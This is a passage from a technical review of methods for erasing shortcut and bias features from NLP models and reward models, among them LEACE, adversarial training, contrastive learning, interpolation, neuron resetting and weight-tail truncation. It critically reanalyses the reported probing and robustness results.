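### Erasing a feature that predicts the label

A second control tests whether the erasure also removed features that correlate with the erased one. After the erasure, Elazar and colleagues gave the model the correct value of the property as an extra input and retrained the output layer. Accuracy recovered to 97.3% for coarse parts of speech, so losing the property itself can account for the drop, but it reached only 73.8% for grammatical relations, so that erasure had also removed other information.

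Correlation is a serious problem for shortcuts, because a shortcut by definition predicts the label. Take again a representation with one number $m$ for meaning and one number $o$ for full overlap. Suppose that half the pairs have full overlap, and that entailments make up 90% of those pairs and 30% of the rest. Iterative nullspace projection first deletes $o$. The next classifier can still predict overlap from $m$ alone with 80% accuracy, so the method deletes $m$ too, which leaves no information for the task even if the model never used overlap.

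LEACE, a later method by Belrose and colleagues (2023), can avoid this. It makes a single edit to the representations, the smallest one on average that gives examples with and without the feature the same mean. For a feature with two values, let $\delta$ be the difference between the two means, $\mu$ the overall mean and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of the representations. The edit is

$$x' = x - \frac{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}\delta}\;\delta$$

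Linear probes all fail exactly when the mean representation is the same with and without the feature. A linear probe computes a score $w^\top x + b$, so if the means are equal, its average score is the same for both groups. The usual training losses are convex, so within each group, the average loss is at least as high as it would be if every example got the average score. A linear probe therefore can't achieve a lower loss than giving every example the same score.

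In the example above, LEACE replaces $o$ with a constant and shifts $m$ slightly:

| Kind of pair | $m$ before | $m$ after |
|---|---|---|
| Full overlap, entailment | 1 | 0.7 |
| Full overlap, no entailment | 0 | −0.3 |
| Less overlap, entailment | 1 | 1.3 |
| Less overlap, no entailment | 0 | 0.3 |

The average of $m$ is now 0.6 both with and without overlap, and a threshold of 0.5 still separates the labels perfectly. But the four values are all different, so a small network could infer the overlap from them without error. The guarantee covers only linear probes, and only on data with the same statistics as the data used to compute the edit.

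### LEACE as a debiasing method

Ravuru and Srivastava used LEACE to try to debias BERT and RoBERTa by erasing the surface patterns each model relied on. BERT lost about 15 points on MNLI. The table shows the effect on other test data.

| Test data | BERT, standard | BERT, LEACE | RoBERTa, standard | RoBERTa, LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 80.1% | 62.6% | 84.3% | 82.3% |
| MNLI, worst group | 62.1% | 35.2% | 71.3% | 71.3% |
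| HANS, not entailed, any shared words | 9.5% | 50.2% | 80.5% | 94.9% |
| HANS, entailed | over 97% | 72.2% | over 97% | 59.0% |
| HANS, average | 52.4% | 57.3% | 74.5% | 71.6% |

BERT and RoBERTa both answered "entailment" less often on HANS, as expected from erasing an overlap feature. But RoBERTa lost more accuracy on the entailed half than it gained on the non-entailed half, and BERT's average accuracy rose by only five points.

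BERT's drop on MNLI is large for such a small edit, since erasing nine binary patterns removes at most nine of the representation's 768 dimensions. The drop is probably this large because BERT does not store the patterns separately from its prediction. If the encoder merges meaning and overlap into a single number, equalising that number's mean also disturbs the prediction. RoBERTa lost only two points on SNLI, so this entanglement seems to depend on the encoder as well as on the shortcuts, though RoBERTa also had only six patterns to erase.

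Some of the damage may come from the editing procedure. Ravuru and Srivastava describe their edit as an orthogonal projection, which also equalises the means for a single feature but generally changes the vectors more than the formula above. If the classifier keeps its old weights, its thresholds may also be in the wrong place after the edit.

A drop in accuracy after erasing a feature is poor evidence that the model used that feature. For example, Ravuru and Srivastava found eight lists of words, such as "superb" and "excellent", that predict whether a film review is positive. Rewriting reviews to avoid these words while keeping the opinion changed BERT's predicted probabilities by less than one percentage point on average. Erasing the same features with LEACE lowered its accuracy from 92.1% to 72.2%. The model didn't depend on those words, but the directions that encode them also encode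 the reviewer's opinion. This comparison comes from a single training run.

### Editing the sentences

Changing the input doesn't require knowing where the model stores a feature. It also tests the whole network, including any use of the feature in early layers. The difficulty is removing the pattern without changing the correct label.

Ravuru and Srivastava automated the whole process with the system that also supplied their balanced groups. They gave GPT-4o 5,000 MNLI examples without labels, and it proposed 625 patterns as Python expressions. Removing duplicates and faulty code left 172. They tested each for an association with a label on one part of the data, repeated the test on the rest, and kept the ten with the best combined score for strength, coverage and precision.

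An association in the data doesn't show that a model uses the pattern, so GPT-4o then rewrote pairs to remove it while preserving the relation between the sentences. The code checked that the pattern was gone. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, labeled the new pair without being told what the label should be, and a rejected edit went back for another attempt. For each accepted edit, the paired shift is

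$$\Delta p = p(y_k \mid \text{edited pair}) - p(y_k \mid \text{original pair})$$

where $y_k$ is the label that goes with the pattern. A model counts as using the pattern if this probability falls by more than three percentage points on average and a paired significance test confirms the fall. The table gives the average shifts, apparently for BERT, and the verdict for both models.

| Pattern | Label | Edited pairs | Shift in points | BERT | RoBERTa |
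|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 106 | −15.0 | used | used |
| More than half the words shared | Entailment | 188 | −13.2 | used | used |
| High ratio of shared to all words | Entailment | 141 | −11.4 | used | used |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 93 | −11.1 | used | used |
| "Never", "none" or similar in only one sentence | Contradiction | 152 | −8.6 | used | used |
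| Negation word in hypothesis | Contradiction | 421 | −7.9 | used | used |
| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "none" | Contradiction | 47 | −10.1 | used | not shown |
| "There", "is" or similar, then "no" or "none" | Contradiction | 78 | −6.8 | used | not shown |
| "And", "but" or "however", then "never" or "always" | Contradiction | 75 | −6.7 | used | not shown |
| "Always", "all" or "every", then "never", "none" or "no" | Contradiction | 27 | −7.4 | not shown | not shown |

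BERT therefore uses nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa six. The tenth pattern has the strongest association with its label, with odds of contradiction ten times as high when it is present, but the test doesn't show that either model uses it. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as a sign that models don't necessarily use a pattern that correlates strongly with a label in the data. But the shift of 7.4 points is larger than the shifts for two patterns that BERT does use. They calculate that with 27 edited pairs, the test had only a 34% chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed, so it remains unclear whether the models use the tenth pattern.

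### What else an edit changes

Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that an edit can't hold every other property of the input fixed. They also usually removed all the patterns in a pair together, so the resulting shift is an upper limit on any one pattern's contribution. In their data on toxic comments, for example, removing interjections along with the other patterns lowered BERT's toxicity probability by 24 points, but removing interjections alone had no significant effect.

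Their own sample edit for MNLI has a different problem, which is that it leaves a negation in place. In the original hypothesis, neither Hindu nor Buddhist temples in Nepal may take the pagoda form because "no one knows" the style. In the edited version, the temples "cannot" use it because the style is "unknown". The code counts the negation as removed because its list contains "can't" but not "cannot". A model that relies on negation could treat both versions alike, and the shift would then understate its reliance.

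Edits that change the correct label can also make a model seem to rely on the feature more than it does. A human reviewer checked 50 of the accepted MNLI edits and found the label clearly preserved in 45. The other five were borderline, such as "never" softened to "rarely". If a tenth of the edits changed the correct label and the model's predictions changed to match, this could produce a shift of up to ten points, as large as many of those in the table. Label changes can't be the whole explanation, since both models were tested on the same edits and RoBERTa's predictions hardly changed for three of the patterns.

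Edits of the same size that leave the pattern in place would be the equivalent of deleting random directions. The film reviews partly substitute for such edits, because they show that rewriting a text doesn't by itself lower a model's confidence.

### The shift after debiasing

The same edits can test whether debiasing reduces a model's use of the patterns. Ravuru and Srivastava tested BERT debiased with product of experts and with three versions of DFR. They report the reduction in the average size of the shift, with its standard deviation over three training runs.

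| Method | What it trains | Reduction in shift |
|---|---|---|
| DFR | Classifier, on balanced groups | 62.3% ± 6.3 |
| DFR with a random sample added | Classifier, on balanced groups and ordinary data | 60.2% ± 4.7 |
| DFR on the full model | Encoder and classifier | 61.9% ± 5.9 |
| Product of experts | Encoder and classifier | 51.7% ± 22.8 |

All four methods reduced the shift by more than half on average, but none eliminated it. If the reduction applied equally to every pattern, removing the "more than two shared words" pattern would still lower the probability of entailment by about six percentage points after DFR and seven after product of experts. By this measure, the debiased models still use the shortcuts.

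Plain DFR reduced the model's use of the patterns without changing how the encoder represents them. The encoder was frozen, so any probe of it would give the same score before and after retraining, but the patterns' effect on the output fell by 62%.

A smaller shift doesn't necessarily mean better reasoning. Plain DFR reduced the shift the most, but it lowered BERT's accuracy on MNLI and didn't help on HANS. Product of experts reduced the shift the least and had the highest HANS score of the four methods. Its standard deviation was 22.8 points, so its true reduction could be well above or below DFR's, which makes ranking the methods by reduction unreliable.

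A general loss of confidence could explain the mismatch. Suppose an edit lowers the probability of entailment from 90% to 75%. With two labels, if all the model's log-odds were divided by four, the same edit would lower the probability from 63% to 57%. The shift would shrink by more than half, but the model's answers would stay the same. Reporting the shift in log-odds alongside the model's overall confidence would reveal such a case.

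The measure also leaves out the direction of the average shift, so leftover reliance and over-correction can produce the same score. Reporting the signed shift for each pattern would distinguish them.

### Resetting neurons in reward models

Researchers have also used interventions on larger models to correct their output. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) deals with reward models, which score a language model's responses and so supply the preferences it trains on. Reward models often favour responses for their style. The paper studies five features: length, paragraph breaks, word overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text.

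On 500 examples, they measured how strongly each neuron's activation correlates with each feature, and selected the neurons at both extremes. Whenever the model scores a response, they replace the activations of these neurons with their median values. Let $r(x, m)$ be the score of response $x$ when the selected neurons have activations $m$, and let $m^*$ be the medians. The model then compares two responses by

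$$r(x_1, m^*) - r(x_2, m^*)$$

The selected neurons have the same values for both responses, so they can't contribute to the difference between the scores. The method reset 1.7% of the neurons in GRM, a model with 2 billion parameters, and 0.085% in the larger FsfairX.

The effect on biased preferences was small and uneven. Shinoda and colleagues had both models choose between responses to 60,000 prompts and counted how often the preferred response had more of a feature. For GRM, the share fell from 54.9% to 51.7% for length and from 67.6% to 61.9% for exclamation marks, but rose from 55.5% to 56.0% for overlap. For FsfairX, it rose slightly for four of the five features. On test pairs where the better response is shorter, FsfairX's accuracy rose from 77.9% to 78.0%, whereas subtracting a length penalty raised it to 85.1%.

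Most of the selected neurons are in the early layers, and the later layers can still compute length or overlap from neurons that the method doesn't change. The intervention therefore blocks some paths from the feature to the score, and only while it is running. It doesn't remove the feature from the model. FsfairX's preferences suggest that the intervention blocked very little in that model.

### Averaging over edited inputs

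Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, leave the model as it is and change what goes into it. For each input $x$, they produce one version $x_s$ for every possible value $s$ of the shortcut, run the model on all of them, and take a weighted average of the predictions:

$$f(x) = \sum_s w_s\, p(y = 1 \mid x_s)$$

If the edits change only the shortcut, all originals with the same content produce the same set of versions. The average over those versions then cannot depend on the original's shortcut value, as long as the averaging weights don't depend on it either.

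Matton and colleagues assume, as Clark and colleagues do for product of experts, that the shortcut and the rest of the input are independent given the label. Each value of the shortcut then adds a constant to the model's log-odds. Gender is the shortcut in one of their tasks, where the model classifies the subject of a biography as an attorney or a paralegal. Suppose one gender makes up 95% of the attorneys in the training data and 5% of the paralegals. If the job description alone makes "attorney" 80% likely, the model's probability for "attorney" is 98.7% when the subject is of that gender and 17.4% when the subject is of the other.

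The plain average of these is 58%, which is too low, but the same distortion applies to every biography, so their ranking is still correct. Getting the right probability requires weighting each version by its gender's share of the training examples with the same content, here 77% and 23%, which gives exactly 80%. Those shares are normally unknown, so Matton and colleagues estimate them from the probability that the language model assigns to each edited text. When the estimate appears unreliable in their checks, they use equal weights.

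They fine-tuned six models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters on data where the shortcut had this strength, then tested them on data where its relationship to the correct answer was reversed. The second task was to grade solutions to math problems, with a user's opinion of the solution as the shortcut. The scores are AUROC, the chance that the model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5.

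| Training | Task | Model alone | Averaged over edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on text and label | Mathematics | 0.06 | 0.73 |
| Fine-tuned on text and label | Occupation | 0.27 | 0.93 |
| Fine-tuned on label only | Mathematics | 0.08 | 0.68 |
| Fine-tuned on label only | Occupation | 0.38 | 0.95 |
| No fine-tuning | Mathematics | 0.11 | 0.61 |
| No fine-tuning | Occupation | 0.76 | 0.79 |

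A score of 0.06 means that the model almost always follows the user's opinion. Averaging raises the score to 0.73 without changing any weights, so the model already had the knowledge needed to grade the solutions. The gain is small for occupations without fine-tuning, where the models had relied much less on gender.

Averaging over edited versions of an input cancels the shortcut's effect only in the final answer. The feature is as present in these models as before, and they still use it. One of the checks that Matton and colleagues run measures that use as the average difference in log-odds between versions of the same input. Anyone who queries the model directly, without the edits, gets answers that show the shortcut's full effect. The method also requires that someone has identified the shortcut and can list and swap its values, which is easy for an opinion at the end of a prompt and much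 harder for word overlap between two sentences.

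## Training methods that try to take the feature out

The four debiasing losses don't directly train the representation to drop the shortcut. Several other methods act on the representation itself, or on the weights that produce it. Some make a shortcut harder to extract, but no experiment with these methods has so far shown a shortcut disappearing. In one clear case, the feature only became harder for one kind of probe to find.

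### Adversarial training and gradient reversal

Adversarial training adds a second classifier, the adversary, which learns to predict the unwanted feature from the representation. The encoder learns to help the main classifier and to hinder the adversary. Let $\theta$ stand for the encoder's weights, $\phi$ for the adversary's and $\eta$ for the learning rate. Each training step makes two changes:

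$$\phi \leftarrow \phi - \eta\,\frac{\partial L_{\text{adv}}}{\partial \phi}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\left(\frac{\partial L_{\text{task}}}{\partial \theta} - \lambda\,\frac{\partial L_{\text{adv}}}{\partial \theta}\right)$$

The first change lowers the adversary's loss. The second lowers the loss on the main task and, because of the minus sign in front of $\lambda$, raises the adversary's loss. Researchers usually implement this with a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary. The layer passes the representation forward unchanged and multiplies the gradient by $-\lambda$ on the way back, so one ordinary training step makes both changes.

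The adversary may do no better than chance while the feature is still in the representation, because the encoder is trained only against the adversary's current weights. Suppose one number in the representation is 1 for pairs with full word overlap and −1 for the rest, and the adversary predicts overlap whenever the number is positive. If the encoder flips the sign, the adversary is wrong every time, which gives it a higher loss than guessing would, but the representation has lost no information. Once the adversary has adjusted, the encoder can flip the sign again. The adversary's accuracy may average 50% over many such cycles, but a new classifier trained on the encoder's representations at any one moment would be right every time.

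The proper check is therefore to freeze the encoder and then train a new classifier to predict the attribute from its output. Elazar and Goldberg (2018) ran this check on tweets in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*. Their main tasks were to predict a tweet's sentiment or whether it mentioned another user, and they tried to remove the author's race, gender and age. An automatic method assigned the race labels using the author's location and words, so the text predicts them unusually well. Guessing gives 50% accuracy on every attribute. The new classifier had the same architecture as the adversary and trained on the same tweets.

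| Main task | Attribute | New classifier, no adversary in training | New classifier, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

The adversary's accuracy was about 50% in all four cases. Adversarial training removed more than half of the recoverable signal for race in the sentiment task but very little for gender. The new classifier did even better on tweets not used in the adversarial training, reaching 59.7% for race in the sentiment task.

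Elazar and Goldberg found that new classifiers could recover the attributes even from the tweets used to train the encoder and adversary, with accuracies between 58.1% and 64.3%, so the leak isn't just a failure to generalize to new tweets. Restarting the adversary with fresh weights at intervals didn't help, so the sign-flipping cycle is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Rare words seem to matter. Tweets for which the new classifiers consistently identified the author's race contained rarer words than tweets for which they were at chance, and an encoder gets few chances to adjust how it treats a rare word. Using five adversaries at once lowered the accuracy of recovering race from 56.0% to 54.8%, but with ten, the model could no longer learn the main task.

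### Hypothesis-only clues in inference

For natural language inference, Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues (2019) gave the adversary a broader target in *On Adversarial Removal of Hypothesis-only Bias in Natural Language Inference*. The adversary had to predict the inference label from the hypothesis alone, which is possible only through clues such as negation words. They used InferSent, an LSTM model that encodes the premise and the hypothesis separately, which gives the hypothesis its own vector.

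The model's accuracy on SNLI's test set fell only from 84.2% to 83.6%, and the adversary did badly, as intended. But the hypothesis encoder's vectors still contained the clues. When Belinkov and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a new classifier on its vectors, that classifier was nearly as accurate as a model trained from scratch on hypotheses.

One possible reason is that the pretrained word vectors that feed the encoder already carry the clues, and Belinkov and colleagues never updated those vectors. In a control, a classifier on top of an encoder with random, untrained weights got 63.3% of the labels right from the hypothesis alone, compared with 34.3% for always giving the most common label. Elazar and Goldberg combined parts of a leaky encoder with parts of a better-protected one and found that, in their own models, the recurrent network accounted for more of the leak than the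 word vectors did.

Belinkov and colleagues also tried a method without a separate adversary. They replaced the premise with a random one in a share of the training pairs and reversed the gradient into the hypothesis encoder, which penalises right answers that the premise can't have helped with. At strong settings, the new classifier did worse than it had on the random encoder, but the model's accuracy also fell, from 84.2% to 78.3% on the test set and from 68.0% to 55.6% on the hard subset, in which hypothesis-only clues mislead. Losing only those clues should have reduced accuracy less on the hard subset than on the full test set. The drop was instead twice as large, which looks more like general damage to the hypothesis vector.

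Belinkov and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but they think the loss mainly affects the clues, because one version of the model answered "contradiction" much less often when a hypothesis contained a give-away word. However, most hypotheses with those words really are contradictions, so answering "contradiction" less often isn't an improvement in itself.

### Clues that are also content

The word "sleeping" shows why it is difficult to remove a shortcut feature. In SNLI, 88% of the hypotheses that contain it are contradictions, so the word alone often predicts the label. But a reader also needs the word to see that "The dog is sleeping on the ground" conflicts with "A dog runs through the woods near a cottage". If the hypothesis vector contained no information about the label, it could not clearly distinguish "sleeping" from other activities, and the main classifier would miss the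 conflict.

Adversarial training can favour hiding a useful feature over removing it, because keeping the feature in a form that the adversary can't read would lower the adversary's success without hurting the main task.

A correlation between the shortcut and the label creates a related problem, even if the model never uses the shortcut. In the earlier example, half the pairs have full overlap, and entailments make up 90% of those pairs and 30% of the rest. The right answer alone therefore helps an adversary predict overlap, so the training penalises the encoder for representing that answer. By Zhao and Gordon's bound, if a representation hid overlap completely from every adversary, the error rates in the two groups would add up to at least 60 percentage points, an average of at least 30%. Removal guided by a probe has to use data in which the feature and the label are unrelated, or it can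 remove information the task needs.

Elazar and Goldberg trained on tweets in which sentiment and race were correlated, and found that making race harder to recover also lowered accuracy on sentiment. With one adversary, the accuracy of new classifiers trained to recover race fell from 73.5% to 60.6%, and accuracy on sentiment fell from 79.5% to 76.8%. With five adversaries, the figures were 58.6% and 71.5%. The new classifiers were trained on balanced data, so they couldn't do well merely by detecting sentiment.

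### A feature hidden from linear probes

Stacey, Minervini and colleagues used up to 20 adversaries at once on SNLI, again with an LSTM encoder (*Avoiding the Hypothesis-Only Bias in Natural Language Inference via Ensemble Adversarial Training*, 2020). After training, they froze the encoder, trained 20 new linear classifiers on the hypothesis vectors, and reported the result from the best one.

| Size of vector | No adversary | 1 adversary | 5 adversaries | 20 adversaries |
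|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 65% | 44% | 42% | 44% |
| 512 | 65% | 52% | 45% | 44% |
| 2,048 | 66% | 62% | 58% | 53% |

Using more adversaries removes more of the information that a linear classifier can find, and larger vectors require more adversaries. Repeating the comparison between one and five adversaries with ten random seeds gave a significant difference at every vector size above 256. This helps explain the earlier failure, since Belinkov and colleagues used a single adversary on vectors of 2,048 numbers.

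Stacey and colleagues then tried different types of classifier, including a non-linear one with three layers. They used five adversaries for the smaller vectors and ten for the larger ones.

| Adversaries | New classifier | 512 numbers | 2,048 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Linear | 44% | 56% |
| Linear | Non-linear | 66% | 66% |
| Non-linear | Linear | 55% | 61% |
| Non-linear | Non-linear | 60% | 62% |

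In the smaller vectors, adversarial training mostly changed the form of the clues rather than removing them. A linear classifier's accuracy fell from 65% to 44%, but a non-linear classifier still got 66% from the same vectors. Testing with only linear classifiers would therefore have overstated how much was removed. Stacey and colleagues don't report the non-linear classifier's accuracy without adversarial training, so some information may have been lost.

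Stacey and colleagues argue that if a linear classifier can't relearn a bias, a model with a linear classifier can't base its decisions on that bias. This holds when both classifiers have the same inputs, but their results don't quite meet the condition, because the relearned classifier's 44% accuracy is still about ten points better than always giving the most common label.

They also conclude that models generalise better as they lose more of the bias. With 20 adversaries, accuracy rose by an average of 2.5 points over 13 test sets, compared with 1.6 points for one adversary and 1.2 for product of experts. Most of the 2.5-point gain comes from two test sets, and the average gain over the other eleven is 0.6 points. On SNLI's hard subset, which most directly tests reliance on hypothesis-only clues, product of experts gained 4.2 points and the 20 adversaries gained 1.7, even though product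 of experts doesn't try to remove the bias from the representation. However, product of experts lost 3.9 points on the ordinary test set, where the 20 adversaries gained 0.8.

### The charge of covering up

The claim that debiasing only hides a feature comes from research on social bias in word vectors. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) examined two methods that rely on a "gender direction", the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she". One method takes existing word vectors and sets their component along this direction to zero, except for words such as "mother" that are gendered by definition. The other trains new vectors with most of the gender information in the last coordinate, which the user then drops.

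These methods remove almost all the bias as they define it, but the words' original gender associations can still largely be recovered from the vectors. Gonen and Goldberg took the 1,000 words with the strongest bias before debiasing, half male and half female, and sorted them into two clusters without using gender labels. The clusters matched the original associations 92.5% of the time for the first method, compared with 99.9% before debiasing, and 85.6% for the second. They also trained a non-linear classifier on the associations of 1,000 words and tested it on 4,000 others. Its accuracy was 88.9% for the first method and 96.5% for the second, compared with more than 98% for ordinary vectors.

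The associations survive because debiasing changes a word's distance from "he" and "she" but leaves most other distances unchanged. "Nurse" is no longer closer to explicitly feminine words than to masculine ones, but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Gonen and Goldberg describe the effect as "mostly hiding the bias, not removing it".

This is a weaker kind of hiding than in the adversarial experiments. The clustering algorithm separates two clusters with a flat boundary, so a linear classifier could use the same boundary. Deleting one direction had not protected the vectors even against linear probes, whereas LEACE does provide that protection on the data used to fit it. The experiment also involves no task and no trained model, so it is evidence only about encoding.

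### Contrastive training

Lyu and colleagues' own method, debiasing contrastive learning (DCT), takes each training example as an anchor and selects other examples to pull closer to it (positives) or push away from it (negatives).

Lyu and colleagues use contrastive learning, with positives that have the same label as the anchor but a different shortcut. To find them, they train a TinyBERT as the bias-only model and collect the examples for which it gives a wrong label a probability of at least 0.6, because the shortcut probably misleads it on these. From the ones that share the anchor's label, they take the 150 farthest from the anchor. Negatives have a different label but a similar shortcut. The main negative is the example closest to the anchor in the bias-only model's representation, so the choice changes from epoch to epoch as that representation changes. They take further negatives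 from a store of recent examples.

Suppose the anchor is the entailed pair "The nurse and the pilot left" and "The pilot left", which has full overlap. A suitable positive is "The pilot slept" and "Someone was asleep", an entailment with little overlap. A suitable negative is "The nurse thanked the pilot" and "The pilot thanked the nurse", which has full overlap but isn't an entailment. If $z$ is the anchor's representation, $P$ the set of positives and $N$ the set of negatives, the contrastive loss is

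$$L_{\text{DCT}} = -\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{j \in P} \log \frac{\exp(z \cdot z_j/\tau)}{\sum_{k \in N}\exp(z \cdot z_k/\tau)}$$

The constant $\tau$ is 0.04, which is so small that the nearest negatives have nearly all the influence. The total loss is 90% ordinary cross-entropy and 10% contrastive loss.

The gradient shows why this can affect the overlap feature when the output losses may not. Let $\bar z_P$ be the average of the positives and $q_k$ the share of negative $k$ in the sum under the fraction. Then

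$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{DCT}}}{\partial z} = \frac{1}{\tau}\left(\sum_{k \in N} q_k z_k - \bar z_P\right)$$

A training step moves the anchor towards its positives and away from its nearest negatives. The difference between the positives and negatives can lie in any direction, but the gradient of an output loss always lies in the plane set by the final classifier. In the example, the positive lacks overlap and the negative has it, so the step makes the anchor's overlap less visible.

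Probing confirmed that the shortcut features became harder to extract. Compression was lower than after standard fine-tuning in all seven comparisons across MNLI, SNLI and FEVER. The largest drop was for negation on SNLI, from 4.08 to 2.25. For overlap on MNLI, compression fell from 3.29 to 2.79, and the probe's accuracy fell from 88.8% to 85.4%. HANS accuracy rose from 61.2% to 68.3% with no loss on MNLI.

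The overlap feature is still plainly present. A probe that used only whether a pair was an entailment would detect overlap about 78% of the time, so the label alone probably doesn't account for the 85.4%. In Mendelson and Belinkov's experiments, which had nearly the same baseline, pretrained BERT had an overlap compression of 1.9, so DCT seems to undo only part of the increase that fine-tuning causes.

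Lyu and colleagues also plot 200 HANS pairs, and DCT separates the entailed pairs from the others much better than standard fine-tuning does. This suggests that the model has learned more about what distinguishes the two kinds of pair, which could by itself account for the better HANS score. The plot can't show that the overlap feature is weaker, because every pair in HANS has full overlap. Replacing both sampling strategies with random choices lowered HANS accuracy to 63.2%, so the choice of examples matters. Without probes of the random-choice version, it's unclear whether the weaker overlap feature or the better separation produced the gain.

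### Interpolated learning

Interpolated learning (InterpoLL), which Korakakis and colleagues proposed, mixes the representations of different examples during training. It starts by dividing the training data with a small auxiliary model. Examples that this model gets right form the majority, which the shortcut probably solves, and the rest form the minority. For each majority example $x_i$, the method picks a random minority example $x_j$ with the same label and replaces the representation of $x_i$ with

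$$z_i = (1-\lambda)\,f_{\text{enc}}(x_i) + \lambda\,f_{\text{enc}}(x_j)$$

Here $f_{\text{enc}}$ is the encoder, and $\lambda$ is a new random number between 0 and 0.5 each time, unrelated to the $\lambda$ in gradient reversal. The method leaves the representations of minority examples unchanged and does no mixing at test time.

In the earlier representation, $m$ stands for meaning and $o$ for full overlap. A majority entailment has $m = 1$ and $o = 1$, and a typical minority entailment has $m = 1$ and $o = 0$. Mixing them leaves $m$ at 1 and lowers $o$ to $1-\lambda$, or 0.75 on average. For pairs that are not entailments, mixing leaves $m$ at 0 and raises $o$ from 0 to 0.25 on average. Among the majority examples, the average difference in $o$ between the two labels therefore shrinks by half while the difference in $m$ stays the same, which makes meaning the stronger signal for the final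 classifier.

This procedure doesn't require the encoder to drop $o$. The loss gradient still reaches the representation through the final classifier, so it stays in the same plane as before. Even after mixing, $o$ is at least 0.5 for every majority entailment pair and at most 0.5 for every other majority pair, so it still predicts their labels.

Korakakis and colleagues say the method reduces shortcut features in representations. The table shows MNLI results for this method and DCT, each compared with standard fine-tuning in its own study.

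| | Standard, Lyu and colleagues | DCT | Standard, Korakakis and colleagues | InterpoLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap: compression | 3.29 | 2.79 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Overlap: probe accuracy | 88.8% | 85.4% | 86.9% | 86.7% |
| Subsequence: compression | 3.21 | 2.76 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Negation: compression | 2.44 | 1.88 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| Negation: probe accuracy | 85.4% | 80.3% | 95.1% | 94.8% |
| HANS | 61.2% | 68.3% | 62.4% | 75.6% |
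| MNLI | 84.2% | 84.2% | 84.9% | 84.6% |

Overlap compression is lower under InterpoLL than under most other debiasing methods, but hardly different from that under standard fine-tuning. The difference from standard fine-tuning is 0.2, and both figures have a standard deviation of 0.3 over five runs. This gives a t-statistic of about 1.1, below the 2.3 needed for significance at the 5% level. The evidence supports only the claim that InterpoLL avoids the rise in extractability that other methods cause.

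Even so, InterpoLL has the largest gain on HANS, 13 points. Some of that gain seems to come from using shortcuts less. In another experiment, Korakakis and colleagues added a prefix to each MNLI hypothesis. In training, the prefix named the correct label with probability $p$ and a random label otherwise. At test time it was always random. When $p$ was 0.2, standard fine-tuning and InterpoLL both scored about 80%. When $p$ was 0.8, standard fine-tuning fell to 55.9% and InterpoLL to 72.9%. The InterpoLL model probably still relied on the prefix somewhat, but far less than the standard one.

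Another result is harder to explain as a weakening of the overlap rule. Korakakis and colleagues deleted from the training data all entailments with high overlap and all contradictions with a negation in the hypothesis. InterpoLL still beat standard fine-tuning on HANS by 71.9% to 54.3%, even though models could no longer learn from the data that overlap means entailment. They may have learned the opposite rule instead, which interpolation could also weaken, or InterpoLL may improve features unrelated to the shortcut.

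These numbers need independent replication. Two rows of the probing results are identical, and the paper reports that mislabeling 5% of the training examples cut the MNLI accuracy of standard fine-tuning from 84.9% to 41.8%, a surprisingly large drop for so little noise.

### Does robustness need removal?

If the results hold, a large gain in robustness doesn't require the shortcut to become less extractable. Lyu and colleagues' own comparison also suggests this. With the same bias-only model, product of experts made overlap more extractable and reached 67.3% on HANS, while DCT made it less extractable and reached 68.3%. The one-point difference is about the size of the variation between runs.

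Weakening the feature might still protect ordinary accuracy, as Lyu and colleagues argue, since product of experts loses 2.5 points on MNLI and DCT loses nothing. But confidence regularization also kept its accuracy on MNLI, even though its overlap feature was highly extractable, so weakening the feature isn't the only way to avoid the loss.

These results probably all come from linear probes. Neither Lyu and colleagues nor Korakakis and colleagues describe the probe's architecture, but both follow Mendelson and Belinkov, who used a linear probe. This matters little for InterpoLL, because the linear probe already finds the overlap feature about as easily as before. It matters more for DCT, where the drop from 3.29 to 2.79 could mean that the representation holds less information about overlap, or that some of it has moved into a form that only a non-linear probe can read, as it did in Stacey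 and colleagues' experiments. Running a non-linear probe on both the ordinary and the DCT model would help to distinguish the two explanations. The ordinary model is needed as a baseline for how much a non-linear probe finds without DCT.

### Cutting the tail off a fine-tuning update

Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, edit the weights after training instead of changing the loss. For each weight matrix, they subtract the weights before fine-tuning from those after it. They then break the difference down by singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple pieces in order of size:

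$$\Delta W = W_{\text{ft}} - W_{\text{base}} = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

Each piece maps one direction $v_i$ of the layer's input to one direction $u_i$ of its output, scaled by $\sigma_i$. The method keeps the $k$ strongest pieces, deletes the rest (the tail), and adds the kept pieces to the original weights, with no further training. Sun and Troitskii propose that fine-tuning puts broad task patterns into the strongest pieces and weaker regularities, including shortcuts, into the tail.

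Sun and Troitskii tested three language models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on CivilComments, MNLI, FEVER and a dataset of paraphrased questions. They measured the gap in accuracy between examples that fit the shortcut and examples that go against it. Keeping between 5% and 20% of the pieces reduced the gap in all twelve combinations of model and dataset, while lowering accuracy by less than two points. The reductions ranged from 23% on MNLI to 68% on CivilComments. They claim up to a fivefold reduction on CivilComments, but 68% is only about threefold.

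The method needs no labels for the shortcut, but choosing how many pieces to keep requires them, because Sun and Troitskii report the setting that reduces the gap most, and measuring the gap requires knowing which examples fit the shortcut.

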